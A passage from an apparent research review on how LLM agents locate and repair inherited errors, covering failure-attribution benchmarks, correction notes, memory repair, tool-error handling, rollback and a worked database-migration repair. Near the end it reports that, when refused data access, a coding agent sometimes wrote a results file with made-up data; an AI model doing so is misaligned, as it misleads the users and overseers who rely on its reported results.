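On the short runs, all three of the original methods identified the right step less often than random choice. On the longest runs, with more than 90 steps, their step accuracy fell to nearly zero. ECHO did much better, but part of its advantage may come from using a different model. Its paper lists exactly the same token counts for the older methods as Zhang and colleagues do, which suggests that its results for those methods come from their GPT-4o runs.

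Identifying the agent that made an error is easier than identifying the step, because a team has only a few agents but each may act dozens of times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. A developer deciding whose instructions to rewrite may need only the agent. But when an agent has inherited its own earlier work, the source of the mistake is already clear, and the agent needs the step to decide what to redo.

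An approximate location still helps. When ECHO had the right answer to the original question, its prediction was within five steps of the labelled error in 61.4% of the hand-built team's runs, which would leave at most eleven steps to reread. Other methods can miss by much more. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that when a small Qwen model searched these runs, many predictions were more than 30 steps from the label.

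Recent methods still identify the agent responsible for a failure more accurately than the step where the error occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but every method's step accuracy is markedly lower than its agent accuracy. People also agree less on the step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the three annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

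### Several errors in one run

Suppose an agent reads a price in the wrong currency at step 4 and misreads a date at step 9, and either mistake alone makes its answer wrong. If someone corrects only one of them and the agent otherwise continues as before, the answer is still wrong. Under the formal definition, the error is at step 4, because the definition assumes that everything afterwards goes right, but here the agent would still misread the date.

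A failed run may also have several valid explanations that attribute the failure to different steps and agents, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues placed the start of the error earlier than the benchmark's decisive step. They were looking for the earliest departure that led to the failure, and a language model did their annotation, so the difference doesn't show that the 37 benchmark labels are wrong.

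Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for all the errors in a run and use the links between them. Their system counts how often one kind of error, A, comes before another kind, B, in the same run. It also calculates how much more common B is when A is present:

P(B | A) − P(B | no A).

If error B occurs in half of the runs with error A and a quarter of the runs without it, the difference is 25 percentage points. This is only a correlation, so the system tests the most promising links. A model repairs error A, the agent's reasoning continues from there with all tool outputs held fixed, and another model judges whether B is still present. One link that passed this test was between formatting errors and later failures in handling context. To analyse a new run, a model lists the errors it can find, then looks for the kinds that usually follow them.

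On TRAIL, a benchmark with several labelled errors per run, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for identifying error types from 33.5% to 42.1% in general research tasks and from 26.7% to 39.0% in software tasks. Locating the errors remained much harder. The share of errors for which the model identified both type and location correctly rose only from 13.7% to 15.3% in research tasks and from 1.4% to 2.0% in software tasks. Knowing which errors tend to follow others helps an agent decide what types to look for, but doesn't show it where they are. Holding tool outputs fixed also leaves out any effects an error has through those outputs, such as when a wrong search returns the wrong documents.

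### Testing a suspected cause

All of these methods find the likely source of an error mainly by reading a log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a log can't tell whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. They recommend restoring the agent to a saved point, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting it continue. If it fails as often as before, that part probably wasn't responsible.

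*ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro was built by running this kind of test in reverse. One error was inserted into a successful run, and the result was kept only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. The labels are better supported than the original benchmark's, but a run with one planted error is a simpler problem than a run with several natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

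Such tests are rarely practical for an agent in the middle of a real task. But the agent can still trace wrong inputs back to their source, then look for everything that used the faulty result.

### Five ways to repair the work

Once the agent knows what is wrong, it can repair its context, the outside world, or both. The five main options differ in what they keep.

| Repair | What it keeps | Main risk |
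|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | The false text and all later work | The agent may not know the right value |
| Delete or rewrite the false text | All later work | The context no longer explains damage that still exists outside it |
| Reread the original record | The original evidence | Rereading costs tokens, and the record may itself be out of date |
| Roll back to a saved state | Work done before the save | Good work since then is lost, and some outside changes remain |
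| Restart the task | The user's instructions | All the work has to be repeated, and outside changes remain |

### Appending a correction or deleting the error

In the planning task that Pakhomov and colleagues used, a truthful note about a wrong entry helped the next agent get more of the upcoming entries right. Rewriting the history to look correct did harm while the plan still contained the wrong value.

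A note that gave only the right value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 points for the full note in the same test. A note that identified the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect. The agent therefore needs evidence of the correct value before it can write a useful correction. Pakhomov and colleagues took that value from an answer key, which an agent at work won't have.

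The benefit was also mostly local. Of the note's 15-point gain in the main experiment, 11.6 points came from the entry it named and 3.6 from the others. If three later results depend on a false claim, a correction that names all three is probably safer than one that leaves the next agent to work them out. The harm from the rewritten history was less local, with 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost on entries that the edit hadn't touched, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Some of the differences may reflect work that agents didn't get to finish, because 71% of the runs reached their step limit.

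A mistaken correction can also do damage. In the experiment with simulated apps, some agents inherited a message that a change had failed when it had succeeded. When the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it inherited an accurate success message. According to the false message, no data had changed, so repeating the action was reasonable. An agent that changes "Backup complete" to "Backup failed" without checking could similarly lead the next agent to start a second backup while the first is still running.

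### Repairing a memory or rereading its source

A false statement in a document often gets copied elsewhere. An agent may extract it as a fact, use it in a summary, and combine that summary with others. Correcting the document doesn't correct these copies. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, tested several ways to deal with this, using public intensive-care records and two open models with 7 billion parameters each.

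In one experiment, Chu doubled the recorded dose of one drug for each of 13 patients and then asked two models for a medication list. When the models reread the current documents, they listed the new dose for all 13 patients. Rebuilding the whole memory, or only the facts and summaries that depended on the changed document, led them to list the new dose for 8 or 9 patients. Without an update to the memory, neither model listed the new dose for any patient, and both listed the old dose for 8. Deleting the affected entries without replacing them removed the drug from the memory.

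Models with a repaired memory failed to list the new dose in 18 cases, although the repair had put it in the memory every time. In 16 of those cases, the model had also left the drug out before the change, so many of the failures were probably ordinary omissions. After rereading, only 9 or 10 lists, depending on the model, had the new dose and every other drug, compared with 7 or 8 after the partial rebuild. That difference could easily be chance, and a follow-up designed to confirm the advantage of rereading found no significant result in any of its four main tests.

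Chu also found that rebuilding only the affected parts took a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding everything. But creating, repairing and using the memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens in total as rereading, because the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the short records they came from.

If each use costs about the same, the extra cost of memory after k uses is

ΔC(k) = F + ku,

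where F is the extra cost of building and repairing the memory, and u is the cost of using it once minus the cost of rereading once. Memory can become cheaper only if u is negative. In one test, it saved 12.6 tokens per use after an extra initial cost of 8,213, so it would have taken about 652 uses to break even.

With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Some of this saving came from lost content, because many extractions from the documents Chu had added to lengthen the records stopped early at their length limit. Rereading only the documents relevant to the question was cheapest at every length, and at 10,000 tokens it cost about 5% as much as rereading everything. The task didn't need the added documents, which favours this method. An agent would also have to know which documents are relevant, and a provenance link can show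 this.

### How an error message changes the next action

When a tool reports an error, the agent has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that this decision depends partly on where the error message appears and whether the failed call remains in the context.

Researchers gave models three kinds of error: a temporary failure where repeating the call should work, an invalid call that the model could correct, and a refusal that no further call could fix. When a temporary failure appeared in the ordinary tool output, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always chose the right action after temporary failures and invalid calls.

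As a side effect, this change made Llama models keep calling the tool after a refusal. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, but in only 2% when the failed call had been removed. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model always stopped. Strengthening the instruction without restoring the failed call didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which called a tool again in all 60 tests despite being told "Do not call any tool again."

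For most other models, it made little difference whether the failed call stayed. Keeping it gave an advantage of 3.9 points across seven smaller models and 5.3 points across six larger ones, but the advantage disappeared when the two Llama models were excluded. In histories from a real coding agent, keeping the call helped one model, which got 57.8% of actions correct with it and 45.6% without it. It did not clearly help another, which got 55.6% with it and 51.1% without it. Keeping the failed call seems a sensible default, though the evidence depends heavily on one family of models.

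Woo and colleagues also built a program that detects errors and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The program gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and usually gave none. Another system, which had information about the type of every error, did 16.8 to 18.5 points better, although it put its advice in a less effective position. Correctly identifying the error probably matters more than the position of the advice.

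In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and wrote a results file with made-up data in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively.

The program instructs the agent to repeat a call after a temporary failure. This is safe for reading a file but may not be for sending a payment, because the payment can go through even if the confirmation never arrives. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the action took effect before repeating it, unless the service can recognise and ignore duplicates.

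### Rolling back and restarting

Rolling back returns the agent's context, and ideally its files and databases, to a saved point before the error. It works well when the mistake was an isolated slip and every change since then is in files that the program can restore. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In those cases, the agent also needs a note explaining why the earlier attempt failed.

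A rollback can't undo an email or a payment that has already been sent, and an agent that no longer remembers sending it may send it again. Ordinary software often prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request so the service can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model rewrites the request each time. If the key depends on the wording, a slightly different request gets a different key, and the service treats it as new.

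The saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing two copies would not have revealed the problem. The software had saved the data but not its position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Saving this position removed all the differences. The final scores never changed in this test, but the actions were scripted, so a model had no chance to react differently.

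Restarting is simplest when the agent misunderstood the task from the beginning and has changed little outside its context. In the experiments on conversations that reveal a task piece by piece, GPT-4o did better with the full instructions in a new conversation than at the end of the old one, which gives some support for restarting. But a restart clears only the context. If half-edited files or cancelled bookings remain, the new agent faces the same problem as an agent whose history was cleaned. Someone has to undo those changes first or give the new agent a list of them.

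### Repairing the database migration

Suppose the successor believes "Backup complete" and takes two steps that depend on it. It turns off the old server's nightly snapshots, which are automatic copies of the database, and schedules the old database for deletion at midnight. At nine in the evening, it reads the backup log and finds that the backup crashed because the disk was full. A sensible order for the repair would be:

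1. **Stop the deletion.** The agent cancels the scheduled job and queries the scheduler to confirm that the job is gone. This comes before any further investigation because it has a deadline and the deletion would be irreversible.
2. **Check the current state.** The agent confirms that the old database is intact and that no backup process is still running. It also looks for a partial backup file and keeps it away from anything that might use it as a complete copy.
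3. **Write a correction immediately.** The agent marks "Backup complete" as false in the handoff note and adds that the backup crashed, that nobody may delete the old database, and that snapshots are off. If compaction interrupts the repair, the next agent will then know what remains to be done.
4. **Trace the claim in both directions.** The original tool reply shows that the backup had only started, so the error began when the agent wrote the summary. Other claims of finished work in that summary need checking too. The agent then searches the later record for actions that relied on the backup. It finds the snapshots and the deletion, but an unrelated configuration change can stay.
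5. **Undo the remaining damage.** The agent turns the nightly snapshots back on and runs one to confirm that they work.
6. **Redo the failed work.** The agent frees enough disk space without deleting anything that the company still needs, and starts a new backup under a different name. When the backup finishes, the agent restores it on a spare server and compares it with the old database.
7. **Rewrite every copy of the claim.** The agent updates the handoff note, stored memories and any status report that repeated the error. The new text names the backup that passed the test and records that the deletion was cancelled. The deletion goes back on the task list as something that still needs approval.

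If the agent had read the log after midnight, the old database would already be gone. The last nightly snapshot might be the best remaining copy, and any later changes could be lost. The agent should then stop writing to the old server's disk, where new data could overwrite recoverable files, and tell the administrator at once.
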